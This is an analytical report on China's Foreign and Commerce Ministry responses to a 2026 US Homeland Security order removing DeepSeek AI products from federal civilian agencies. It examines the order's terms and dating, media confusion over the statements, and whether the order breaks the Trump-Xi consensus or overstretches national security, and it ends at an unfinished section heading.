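# China's official response to the US order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, October 2026

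## The US actions of 19 October and the Chinese statements that followed

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order removing the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies. Two Chinese ministries objected the next day. The Foreign Ministry responded with two sentences at a press briefing, and the Commerce Ministry issued a four-paragraph written reply that evening. Within the hour, the Commerce Ministry issued a second written reply, about US sanctions on five other Chinese firms over stolen trade secrets. Some news reports treated the two written replies as one, and one headline attributed the Foreign Ministry's words to DeepSeek.

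Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. (DeepSeek, or 深度求索) is a privately owned company. It became famous abroad in January 2025 with a low-cost reasoning model that kept pace with American rivals, and Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, counts its models among the most popular and powerful Chinese open-weight ones. "Open-weight" means that the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The DHS order covers both DeepSeek's own services and the use of its published models elsewhere. The company's app and website send users' text to its servers in China, but people who download the parameters, or buy software from a vendor that has built them in, can keep their text on machines that DeepSeek can't access.

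The two Chinese ministries state their positions in different forms. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson takes questions at a regular briefing, so the answers tend to be short and depend on what journalists ask. The Commerce Ministry, which handles trade talks, export controls and many of China's countermeasures against foreign restrictions, often uses a written form called 答记者问, or "answer to a reporter's question". It posts a question from an unnamed reporter on its website with an answer from an unnamed spokesperson, and the Chinese media reprint both word for word. This is best read as a ministry statement whose wording officials have had time to choose, although it resembles an exchange at a press conference.

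### What the DHS order requires

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order, formally named Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, with a copy to the director of the Office of Management and Budget. It is an appendix to a notice signed by the department's general counsel and published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as document 2026-21447. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of the order's text and quotes the notice at length.

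Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government bar products it considers risky from its purchasing and networks. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from several agencies, first reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation. The secretary of defense, the secretary of homeland security or the director of national intelligence can then turn the recommendation into an order, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The order described there came from the intelligence director's office, which was using the power for the first time, and applied to Acronis, a Swiss software company, in contracts that involve the intelligence community. It took effect on 11 July 2025 but became public only on 18 September, so there was a precedent for an order being in force for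 weeks before outsiders could read it.

The DHS order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates "immediately after issuance of this Order". The ban covers agencies' lists of approved products, their service providers' equipment lists and e-commerce markets. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek products from their information systems at once, unless they seek an exception. This requirement extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Bot Mutiny's account mentions those third-party products under removal but not under the purchasing ban. The difference seems to matter little, since an agency that bought such a product would have to remove it. Because DeepSeek's model weights are open, a vendor in Ohio can build a DeepSeek model into a document-search tool without dealing with the company, and a civilian agency would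 still have to remove the tool.

An agency that wants to keep a product covered by the order must apply in writing, give a "compelling justification" such as damage to a mission-critical function or to the national interest, and describe any other safeguards it could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS responsible for civilian government networks, approves or refuses each request. Johnson says agencies must apply 60 days in advance, but Bot Mutiny quotes the order as requiring requests "within 60 days of the issuance of this order", and the quoted wording is the better guide. If the 60 days run from the order's date, 24 July, the window closed on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public learned of the order. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) also treats the window as expired, and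 found nothing in the public documents on whether any agency had applied.

The order does not cover national security systems or the secure compartmented information systems that hold closely guarded intelligence. Bot Mutiny cites TechCrunch reporting that a law of December 2025 had already targeted the use of DeepSeek in national security systems on the intelligence side, and that the DHS order extends the restrictions to the civilian side. Private businesses and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). However, under the federal rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, an order of this kind can bind companies in their role as federal contractors or subcontractors.

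The order falls short of a national ban but goes further than earlier restrictions. Federal agencies had previously decided for themselves whether to block DeepSeek; Johnson gives the US Department of Commerce as an example. The order replaces that discretion with a single rule and includes no cost estimate. The homeland security secretary must review the order within a year and then annually. During the removal, DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, log activity more fully and flag anything unusual.

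The signed text lists 24 July as the order's original release date, although much of the Chinese commentary treats the order as an October event. DHS filed the notice for public inspection on 19 October, 87 days after the July date, and the Federal Register published it on 20 October. Johnson, however, dates Mullin's letter directing the exclusion to 26 June. EconoTimes noticed the conflict and found no explanation in the public order. The July date is better supported because it appears in the signed appendix.

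DHS's main stated concern is that government data could reach the Chinese authorities through DeepSeek's servers. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) says that the order applies to more than the DeepSeek-hosted services it discusses. Also on 19 October, the US State Department sanctioned five other Chinese firms under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, over stolen Google trade secrets.

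### Mao Ning's two sentences

News of the notice came out in Johnson's article, which went online at 15:27 UTC on 19 October (23:27 in Beijing). The Foreign Ministry responded less than sixteen hours later, at its regular briefing on 20 October, when a reporter from the French news agency AFP asked spokesperson Mao Ning about the restrictions on DeepSeek and the possible transfer of sensitive data to China. The state news agency Xinhua reported the reply in Chinese at 15:16, in *外交部：中方一贯反对将科技经贸问题政治化* (邵 and 董, 2026), and in English at 16:10, in *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026).

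Mao replied in two sentences. In the first, she restated China's objection to governments stretching the concept of national security too far and politicizing science, technology and trade. In the second, she promised to "resolutely safeguard the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies". She didn't address the part of the question about data or mention any understanding between the two presidents, and she gave no argument that the general complaint applied to this order.

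The first sentence contains the charge that the rest of the Chinese response builds on. The Chinese phrase is 泛化国家安全概念, which official English texts translate as "overstretching the concept of national security". It means citing security where no real security interest is at stake. Mao prefaced it with 一贯, "consistently", so by her own account she was repeating an established line. The Chinese dispatch is also worded more loosely than the order. It refers to AI tools from Chinese companies "such as DeepSeek", as though the order named several.

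### The Commerce Ministry's first reply

The Commerce Ministry's answer on the DHS order, hereafter "the first reply", came out about six hours after Mao's remarks. The earliest time stamp is 21:17 Beijing time, on the Phoenix news portal's *美国发布针对DeepSeek的禁令，商务部回应* (凤凰网, 2026). At 21:38 Xinhua carried the full text, sourced to the ministry's website, as *商务部新闻发言人就美国土安全部发布针对中国企业的联邦采购排除和移除命令通知答记者问* (2026). The title follows the usual formula of a spokesperson answering a reporter's question, here about a DHS notice of an exclusion and removal order "against Chinese companies".

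The unnamed reporter names DeepSeek and its affiliates, describes both the purchasing ban and the duty to remove, and correctly limits the measure to civilian agencies. The only date in the question is 19 October, when, according to the reporter, DHS "announced" the ban. Neither the question nor the answer mentions July.

The answer opens with a formula. The ministry has noted the situation, and China is strongly dissatisfied and firmly opposed.

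In the second paragraph, the spokesperson discusses only China. The spokesperson says the Chinese government gives equal weight to development and security, wants AI to put people first and do good, and ensures that AI is "safe, controllable and reliable". The English wording is from *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), a report by the state-run newspaper Global Times. As evidence, the spokesperson cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other unnamed laws. The spokesperson adds that Chinese AI companies provide safe services, obey the laws of the countries where they operate and are widely welcomed by users. This is the closest the ministry comes to answering DHS on the facts, but it offers general assurances and addresses none of the specific risks in the order, such as the location of the servers or the collection of personal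 data through user accounts.

In the third paragraph, the spokesperson first accuses the United States of disregarding the "important consensus" (重要共识) that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump reached, and of ignoring the larger interests of the trade relationship. The spokesperson then repeats, in harsher terms, the charge that Mao had made in the afternoon, calling the order a "typical" case of overstretching national security and abusing administrative means to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson adds that Washington is using security as a cover for containment, and says this damages the rights of Chinese companies, fair competition in the market and normal commercial cooperation on AI between the two countries. The paragraph contains no legal claim. The spokesperson appeals to the leaders' consensus where a legal complaint might cite a treaty article, and doesn't cite a trade agreement,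 a World Trade Organization rule or a provision of US law that the order might break.

In the fourth paragraph, China "urges" (敦促) the United States to respect facts and market rules, correct its mistake at once, stop suppressing Chinese companies and revoke the restrictions. It then "hopes" (希望) that the United States will carry out the leaders' consensus, meet China halfway and make good use of the AI dialogue mechanism, the channel for talks on AI that the two governments opened in September 2026 within their trade consultations. The paragraph ends by reserving the right to take "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harms China's interests. The ministry's call for more talks just before this warning suggests that it wanted to protest the order while preserving the relationship.

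The spokesperson's four-paragraph reply never mentions DeepSeek by name. It refers twice to "Chinese AI companies" and three times to "Chinese companies". This may be no more than drafting habit, since the ministry's own title has the same plural and DeepSeek's name was already in the question. But the assurances about safe service and respect for local law cover the industry as a whole, so the ministry never vouches for DeepSeek's own handling of data, about which DHS had made specific allegations. The plural also makes the US measure look broader than it is. Johnson notes that DeepSeek's is the only Chinese AI model named in the order, although US officials have also worried about other Chinese developers of open-weight models, including Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

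The English version in Global Times, which carried the first reply alone at 23:03, puts the accusation before the passage on Chinese AI governance, reversing the order in the Chinese text. It also translates 重要共识 as "important common understandings" near the top and "important consensus" near the end. The Chinese text uses the same phrase in both places, and the difference in English carries no meaning.

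### How two replies became one story

The second reply, the ministry's answer on the trade-secret sanctions, was online by 22:02 in *商务部新闻发言人就美以窃取商业秘密为由制裁中国企业答记者问* from 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site. The business daily 每日经济新闻 had the same text online at 22:05, in *商务部新闻发言人就美以窃取商业秘密为由制裁中国企业答记者问* (2026). The question concerns only the five sanctioned firms. The spokesperson denies that the rise of Chinese AI companies has anything to do with theft, and does not mention DeepSeek, the DHS order or the leaders' consensus.

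By a little after ten in the evening there were two texts on two subjects. Xinhua's English service then combined them in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), time-stamped 23:58. The story starts with a summary of the first reply, turns to the sanctions with the word "Meanwhile", and then returns to the first reply for its demands. It omits DeepSeek's name and describes the DHS order as telling agencies to stop using AI products "from Chinese companies". The headline uses the word "sanctions", which fits the measure against the five firms but not the DHS order, which is a purchasing rule.

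The merger most distorts the denial of theft. In the combined story, the denial appears to be part of China's answer to the DHS order, which would make it irrelevant, because DHS's reasons for the order concern data and software security. Bot Mutiny observes that the order doesn't even cite the 8 September advisory in which CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation, that is, training their models on the outputs of American ones. Beijing was answering a charge that the State Department made against other companies on the same day as the order, but a critic who read only the English story might well complain that nobody had made such a charge.

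Xinhua's version also places the appeal to the leaders' consensus and the AI dialogue mechanism after the paragraphs on trade secrets, so the appeal seems to apply to the sanctions as well. The ministry had invoked both only in connection with DeepSeek. The warning in the ministry's first reply was conditional on substantive harm to China's interests, and the warning in its second on Washington failing to correct its mistake soon. Xinhua leaves out both conditions and ends with a single warning of "all necessary measures" to protect both the country and its enterprises.

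Chinese-language coverage did better, but it had some of the same problem. On 21 October the same financial site, 华尔街见闻, reprinted a Global Times report, *美接连出台措施限制中国人工智能企业，中方：将采取必要措施予以回应*, which says plainly that the ministry responded twice and quotes each reply under the measure it answers. The article's first paragraph nonetheless combines the first reply's demand to stop the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies with the second reply's "or else". The report also wrongly says that the order did not spell out the alleged security risks and set no deadline for removal. The order has a section headed "Summary of Risks from Source", which Bot Mutiny quotes extensively, and it calls for removal immediately upon issuance.

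English-language coverage also caused confusion over who was speaking. The best-known quotation attributed to DeepSeek about the order, which denounces the "overstretching of the concept of national security", came from Mao Ning, a diplomat. Fortune's headline for an Associated Press report, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026), attributed the words to DeepSeek. The report itself attributes them to Mao and says that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Bot Mutiny found no company statement in the Federal Register notice or in TechCrunch's coverage. On 21 October, The Dispute Index listed Mao and DHS as the only parties to have responded, and it notes that Mao speaks for the ministry and not for DeepSeek. The company may have commented elsewhere.

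### What officials added on 21 and 22 October

Fewer responses followed over the next two days. On 21 October Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's research academy, told Global Times that the US government was depriving American users of the freedom to choose their technology, and that companies without a choice might end up with riskier tools. Neither ministry had made this argument about harm to the American side, and the Commerce Ministry didn't issue Zhou's remarks as its position.

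On 22 October a more senior official, Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua, told a press conference of the State Council Information Office that the overgeneralisation of security (安全泛化) was one of the world's hard problems, along with the digital divide and the development deficit. According to 东方财富网's *商务部：将与世界各国一道 共建AI国际经贸规则* (2026), a report on a financial portal, Jiang also said that during the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, China would promote an open AI ecosystem and work with other countries on international economic and trade rules for AI. In the report, Jiang mentions neither DeepSeek nor the United States. Some of the vocabulary matches the Commerce Ministry's first reply, but Jiang was presenting a five-year plan and would probably have said much the same without the DHS order. The only known substantive statements on the order are Mao's two sentences and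 the ministry's first reply, all from 20 October.

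## The consensus between Trump and Xi, and whether the order breaks it

In its first reply, the Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of disregarding (罔顾) the leaders' consensus, and later hopes that Washington will implement (落实) it. In the text, which 华尔街见闻 reprinted from the ministry's website, the spokesperson never says what the two presidents agreed or at which meeting. 罔顾 is milder than 违反, "violate", so strictly speaking the ministry hasn't said that the DHS order breaks an agreement. But Washington can implement the consensus only if it contains something fairly definite.

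Trump and Xi met three times in the twelve months before the reply: in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025; in Beijing in May 2026; and in Washington in September 2026. The documents the two governments published after those meetings are the best guide to what consensus the ministry could mean.

### What the presidents agreed at the three meetings

The Busan terms below come from the US account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The main source for the Beijing meeting is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). For the Washington meeting, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list of outcomes, and *Trump, Xi move to ease tariffs on $60 billion trade* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, compares that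 list with the American fact sheet.

| | Busan, October 2025 | Beijing, May 2026 | Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | US trims its fentanyl tariffs and holds off higher "reciprocal" ones for a year; China suspends its retaliatory tariffs (US account) | No cuts in the US account | Both sides: lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way. China calls this an "arrangement", the US "recommendations" |
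| Export controls | China suspends its October 2025 controls on rare earths (US account) | China will address US concerns about rare earth shortages (US account) | Work on rare earth shortages continues (US only) |
| Company blacklists | US suspends for a year a rule extending its blacklists to affiliates; China suspends or removes its listings of some US firms (US account) | Nothing in the US account | Nothing in China's list or in IANS's comparison |
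| AI | Nothing in the US account | Nothing in the US account | Both sides: a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |

Trump and Xi made their most specific promises in Busan. The White House fact sheet names each measure and gives most of the American ones an end date. The United States took ten percentage points off the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl and agreed to keep its heightened reciprocal tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026. The promise closest to DeepSeek's situation was that, for one year from 10 November 2025, Washington would not apply a rule extending its export restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. China would drop or suspend its own listings of American companies made since March 2025 and end its investigations of US chip firms. All of these promises cover particular measures that already existed or were planned. The fact sheet contains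 no general American promise to refrain from new ones.

Chinese documents call this truce the outcomes of the Kuala Lumpur consultations, which negotiators held just before the Busan meeting. They may describe some of the truce's terms differently.

The language of stability comes from the Beijing summit. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to aim for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", based on "fairness and reciprocity". They also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and China committed to buying 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of American farm products. Xi's summary was broader. According to WDEF's *In China summit, Trump touts “fantastic trade deals” with Xi*, a US broadcaster's report that quotes Xinhua, he spoke of important common understandings on keeping economic and trade ties stable and on properly addressing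 each other's concerns. If the ministry took its phrase from a specific text, it was probably this statement by Xi.

It is unclear whether the Beijing talks covered tariff cuts. The Reagan Foundation's *Winning the Competition Not the Negotiation* (2026) quotes Trump as telling reporters on the flight home that "we discussed almost everything except the reduction of tariffs". But a headline in 每日经济新闻 suggests that by 21 May the Commerce Ministry was answering questions about which goods a reciprocal tariff-cutting framework would cover. Trump may have been describing only his own conversation with Xi, while negotiators worked on tariffs separately.

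Beijing also hoped the summit would forestall new US tariffs and export controls, according to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In early June the Heritage Foundation (2026) observed that Washington had so far announced no new tariffs or controls, and that the summit had made no structural changes to the relationship. So China may have got the pause it wanted, but the American account of the summit includes no promise that it will last.

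The September visit added detail but did not fill that gap. Neither government gave tariff rates or a starting date for the cuts on $30 billion of goods each way. According to the American fact sheet, China will import at least ten million tonnes of US coal in each of 2027 and 2028, but China's list omits this. China's list does include the extension of the Kuala Lumpur outcomes, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put at two months beyond 10 November, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). The extension probably covers the suspension of the affiliates rule, which would then run to about 10 January 2027.

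A remark Xi made at the White House on 24 September would support the ministry's complaint much better than any of the eight points do. Xi argued that the two countries are both strong in AI and should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) attributes the remark to Xi alone, and nothing like it appears in the list of things the two presidents agreed on. A US order telling agencies to guard against a Chinese AI company plainly goes against Xi's advice, but Trump never agreed to follow it.

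### "Consensus" and "common understandings"

The ministry's charge depends partly on how strong the word 共识 ("consensus") is. In mid-afternoon on 26 September, Beijing time, Xinhua published the Chinese list of outcomes from Xi's visit to Washington under the headline phrase 八点成果共识. Its English service first translated this as "consensus on eight outcomes", in *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), at 18:50. Three hours later, it published a fuller English list and called the same eight points "deliverables and understandings".

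Xinhua seems to have no fixed policy on choosing between "consensus" and "common understanding". *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) says the two presidents reached a "consensus" over tea at the White House, while another Xinhua article from the same visit, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026), says they reached "common understanding on many issues". By November the agency was using "consensus" again.

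To an English reader, "consensus" still suggests that the parties have settled a question, so a government that disregards one sounds as if it is going back on its word. An "understanding" can be no more than a shared view of how things ought to go. The Chinese word, literally something like "shared recognition", covers both, but the later English version of the September list separates deliverables from understandings. A deliverable is something a government can fail to deliver, such as a tariff cut or a set of talks. The DHS order doesn't prevent any deliverable on China's list, so the accusation has to rest on an understanding.

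The Americans can't object to the word "consensus". The White House wrote in May that Trump had "reached consensus with President Xi Jinping on several issues", and it used the word again in September for the tariff recommendations. But both times a list of specific items followed, so an American official could fairly ask the ministry which item it has in mind.

### The AI dialogue mechanism

In its first reply, the ministry named only one of the September outcomes, the AI dialogue, which was then only about a month old. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the two countries' trade teams, held the first exchange during the eighth round of trade talks, shortly before Xi arrived. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), dated 21 September, describes the exchanges in standard diplomatic terms as candid, in-depth and constructive. On 24 September the Commerce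 Ministry's spokesperson He Yadong placed the conversation within the existing trade consultation mechanism, as 每日经济新闻 reported. This explains why the Commerce Ministry would see the dialogue as a place to raise a complaint about DeepSeek.

The dialogue's published purpose is narrower. Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of incidents related to national security, as Chan mentions in the report on the DHS order. By the end of the state visit, they had agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, to talk again in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, because the Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", while China calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. China's Foreign Ministry said Beijing valued the new American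 term, according to AsiaOne, but China's list of outcomes doesn't use it.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech of 10 November in which Bessent said the talks were meant to get the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents. A longer version of the report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that Bessent hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming and noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the alert channel or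 what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, and the two sides agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The account doesn't mention a November round of the AI dialogue, and it is unclear whether that round took place as a separate meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this claim needs better support. BigGo is a news aggregator, Xinhua's account has no such agreement, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China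 Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump argued at the same summit against global rules that might constrain AI. The dialogue has visibly produced a plan for an alert channel and a general wish to keep humans in charge.

The incident channel and the testing talks have little to do with what software a government office may buy. The channel is for events such as a dangerous malfunction or serious misuse of a model, and the testing talks concern models before release. The ministry could reasonably reply that "risks and benefits" is a broad heading that covers whether DeepSeek's models are safe. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who thought the working groups from the September summit mattered because they could keep disputes from escalating. On this view, a disagreement over DeepSeek belongs naturally in the talks, and asking Washington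 to use them is the most practical suggestion in the ministry's reply. But issuing the order did not necessarily disregard the agreement to hold those talks.

### The ministry's argument, premise by premise

The ministry doesn't spell out its reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. The two presidents agreed to keep economic relations steady.
2. Restricting a Chinese AI company unsettles those relations.
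3. Therefore the order disregards what the presidents agreed.

The first premise is true but incomplete. Both governments say that the presidents want a relationship of "strategic stability", and both describe trade mechanisms meant to support it. Their accounts differ on how much of the relationship the agreement covers. In the American account of the Beijing summit, the Board of Trade manages trade in "non-sensitive goods", and the September tariff recommendations have the same limit. China's list omits it. Washington can therefore say that it agreed to stabilize ordinary trade but remained free to act where it sees a security risk, and an AI system that handles government data is a very clear case of "sensitive". China never publicly accepted that division, but the published texts don't show that the United States agreed to give it up.

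None of these texts mentions government purchasing. The only purchases in them are Chinese purchases of American soybeans, aircraft and coal. The closest American commitment is the suspension of the affiliates rule, which governs what American firms may export to companies connected with blacklisted ones. Because the DHS order applies to what federal agencies may buy and run, Washington can fully honour the suspension and still remove DeepSeek from every civilian agency.

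The second premise is harder to judge. The direct commercial damage is probably small, because DeepSeek's models are mostly free to use, as Chan notes, and the order doesn't apply to private customers. The damage to DeepSeek's reputation could be larger, since state governments, contractors and American allies may take a federal ban as a reason to avoid the company. But the premise concerns relations between the two countries, and any strain from the order didn't show between their leaders. The best evidence comes from Xi, who said in Shenzhen, a month after the order became public, that relations had "generally maintained a stable and positive trajectory". Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging.

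The order may have damaged the relationship even if the relationship survived. Xi also said in Shenzhen that the key to keeping up the momentum was concrete action to implement the consensus, which suggests he thinks the US could be doing more. This objection is fair, but it supports only the weaker claim that the order was unhelpful, and an action can be unhelpful to a relationship without showing contempt for an agreement to improve it.

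Even if both premises are granted, they don't establish that the order breaks the consensus, because a general commitment to stable relations isn't a promise never to restrict the software a government's own agencies use. Such a commitment can still be broken in at least two ways. One country can commit so many hostile acts that the commitment becomes meaningless, in which case the complaint is about a pattern that includes the DHS order. Or it can do something that no one committed to stability would choose, such as making a major decision that affects the other country without any warning. The ministry hints at the first argument when it calls the order a "typical" case of American behaviour, but it doesn't develop either one.

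A stricter reading, that any new restriction on technology disregards the consensus, would also count against China, which had proposed its own limits on the export of certain advanced AI models four days before the ministry's reply. The ministry would presumably answer that China's draft restricts categories of technology, whereas the American order, which it calls "discriminatory", names a single Chinese company and its affiliates. That argument requires the leaders' consensus to include a rule against discrimination, and the closest wording in the published texts is "fairness and reciprocity". If reciprocity is the standard, it also matters which American AI products Chinese government offices are free to buy.

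### What the order's dates do to the charge

The signed order is dated 24 July, ten weeks after the Beijing summit and two months before Xi arrived in Washington, but the ministry writes as though it dates from 19 October. Mullin's letter also falls between the two summits, if Johnson's date of 26 June is right. The apparent deadline for agencies to request exceptions passed on 22 September, the day before the state visit began. By the time Trump and Xi met at the White House, agencies that had followed the order had already stopped buying DeepSeek's products and should have been removing them. DHS disclosed the order 24 days after the visit ended.

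Whether this hurts the ministry's case depends on which consensus the ministry means. The one reached in Beijing in May fits best. Xinhua's *China opposes US listing certain Chinese firms as 'military companies'* (2026) reports that when the ministry protested against that list in June, it expressly tied the consensus to the Beijing meeting. An order signed in July could disregard something the presidents had agreed in May. The problem with this reading is that the Beijing outcomes in the published texts are a general aim of stability and two boards for non-sensitive business. The Busan consensus also predates the order, but its terms are more exact, so it is easier to see that Washington did not promise to refrain from such an order.

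Most readers in October would have thought of the Washington meeting, because it was recent and set up the AI dialogue that the ministry mentions. If the ministry meant that meeting, its charge can't be about issuing the order, which happened in July, two months before the presidents reached their consensus. It would have to be about a later act, such as publishing the order on 19 October or leaving it in force after the visit. The ministry could make that case, since the order continues to bind agencies and Trump could have had it withdrawn. But China would need some sign that the United States had agreed in September to roll back existing restrictions, and the eight points contain none.

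The ministry may be using "the consensus" to mean everything the two presidents have agreed so far, rather than the outcome of a single meeting. He Yadong told reporters on the afternoon of 24 September, Beijing time, that the two leaders' important consensus had guided the trade talks. The White House talks had not yet begun, so he was referring to what the presidents had already agreed. Each summit seems to add to the consensus. This is the most natural reading of the October reply, and it avoids any problem with dates. However, it makes the charge that the order disregards the consensus very hard to test. If the consensus includes everything the presidents have ever said about getting along, almost any unfriendly act could be said to disregard it, and there is no clear way to show that a particular act does.

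The dates also suggest a better argument than the one the ministry made, which is that the United States was not candid. During the state visit, it agreed to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", with "respect" added since the American text of May, and opened a dialogue on AI while an undisclosed order against China's best-known AI company was in force. Stability between governments arguably requires not letting the other side celebrate a new AI dialogue without knowing about such an order. This argument would not depend on any text about government purchasing.

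The ministry did not make this argument in its reply, for reasons that are unclear. The drafters may have worked from the news of 19 October and not considered the earlier date. If Chinese negotiators did not know about the order during the visit, the drafters may also have preferred not to draw attention to that, but American officials could have told the negotiators privately. The argument also has a weakness, since none of the published outcomes requires either government to give notice of a purchasing rule.

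### Why DHS waited 87 days

Chan gives the order's late-July date without a reason for the delay. Two explanations suggest themselves, and both are inferences.

The first explanation is diplomatic. Officials may have held the notice back to avoid spoiling Xi's visit. The timing fits, and the trade-secret sanctions came out on the same day, which suggests that several departments may have been waiting for Xi to leave. The second explanation is ordinary procedure. The earlier order against Acronis became public 69 days after it took effect, with no summit to explain the gap. At that pace, the DeepSeek notice would have appeared on 1 October, less than a week after Xi left, so the precedent accounts for all but 18 days of the delay. One case from a different office is a weak baseline, but it is enough to make the diplomatic explanation unnecessary, though that explanation may still be true.

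If the account of the delay is true, it doesn't clearly help either side. An American official could cite the delay as proof that Washington takes the relationship seriously enough to schedule around it. A Chinese official could say that Washington would not have hidden a harmless order, and that hiding it conceded the ministry's second premise.

### The Entity List entries that Washington held back

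Some evidence of American restraint doesn't depend on guesses about timing. In June 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, although officials had already approved the additions. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's export blacklist, and American firms need a licence to supply the companies on it. A listing could hurt an AI developer that depends on advanced chips much more than losing federal civilian agencies as customers. It would also be closer to what the presidents negotiated, since the Busan truce covered export controls and company listings.

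Washington held back a hundred approved listings, which it would have had little reason to do if it were indifferent to the relationship. This counts against the charge that it ignored the consensus. The DHS order protects the US government's own computers, while the measure that would have restricted DeepSeek's supplies was still on hold as of June. The order followed within weeks, so it looks more like a step officials thought they could take within the truce than an abandonment of it.

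Beijing can answer that declining to impose a severe penalty isn't the same as respecting an agreement, particularly when the penalty remains approved and ready. China might see a list of a hundred companies awaiting publication as more of a threat than a courtesy. BigGo Finance reports that Washington also tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who say the new curbs could test the détente. If the leaders' consensus includes an understanding not to escalate, the chip curbs are a better example of disregarding it than the removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

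The current status of the withheld entries is unclear. Neither China's list of September outcomes nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions them, so there is no sign in either that Washington promised to drop them. The truce runs only until January, though BigGo reports that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. If Washington published the DeepSeek entry during the truce, the ministry could cite a restriction of the kind the two sides dealt with in Busan, and it would have a much stronger case than it has over the DHS order.

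## Whether the order overstretches national security

Both ministries accused the United States of overstretching national security. Anyone can check that charge against the reasons DHS published, and it doesn't depend on what the two presidents agreed.

### Three accusations that travel together

*China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, gives the Commerce Ministry's wording in English. The spokesperson accuses Washington of taking "discriminatory" measures on the pretext of "so-called national security", and calls this overstretching. Mao Ning had paired overstretching with politicizing in her answer that afternoon. Chinese officials often use such words together, sometimes adding 工具化 ("instrumentalizing"), which means much the same as politicizing, but overstretching and politicizing are different accusations.

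A government overstretches national security when its security reason is too weak to justify its action. It politicizes technology or trade when its real motive is something other than security, such as slowing a rival. It discriminates when it restricts a firm because of its nationality and would not restrict a domestic firm that posed the same risks.

The charges of overstretching national security, acting in bad faith and discriminating can each be true without the others. An official who overreacts to a tiny risk overstretches national security, but may do so in good faith. Another may have an excellent security reason but act only to hurt a competitor. A government that banned every AI model from its offices on weak grounds, including American ones, would be overstretching without discriminating. So evidence for one charge often doesn't support another. Mullin's motives, for example,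 have no bearing on where DeepSeek keeps its servers.

### Mao Ning's answer in 2025 and in 2026

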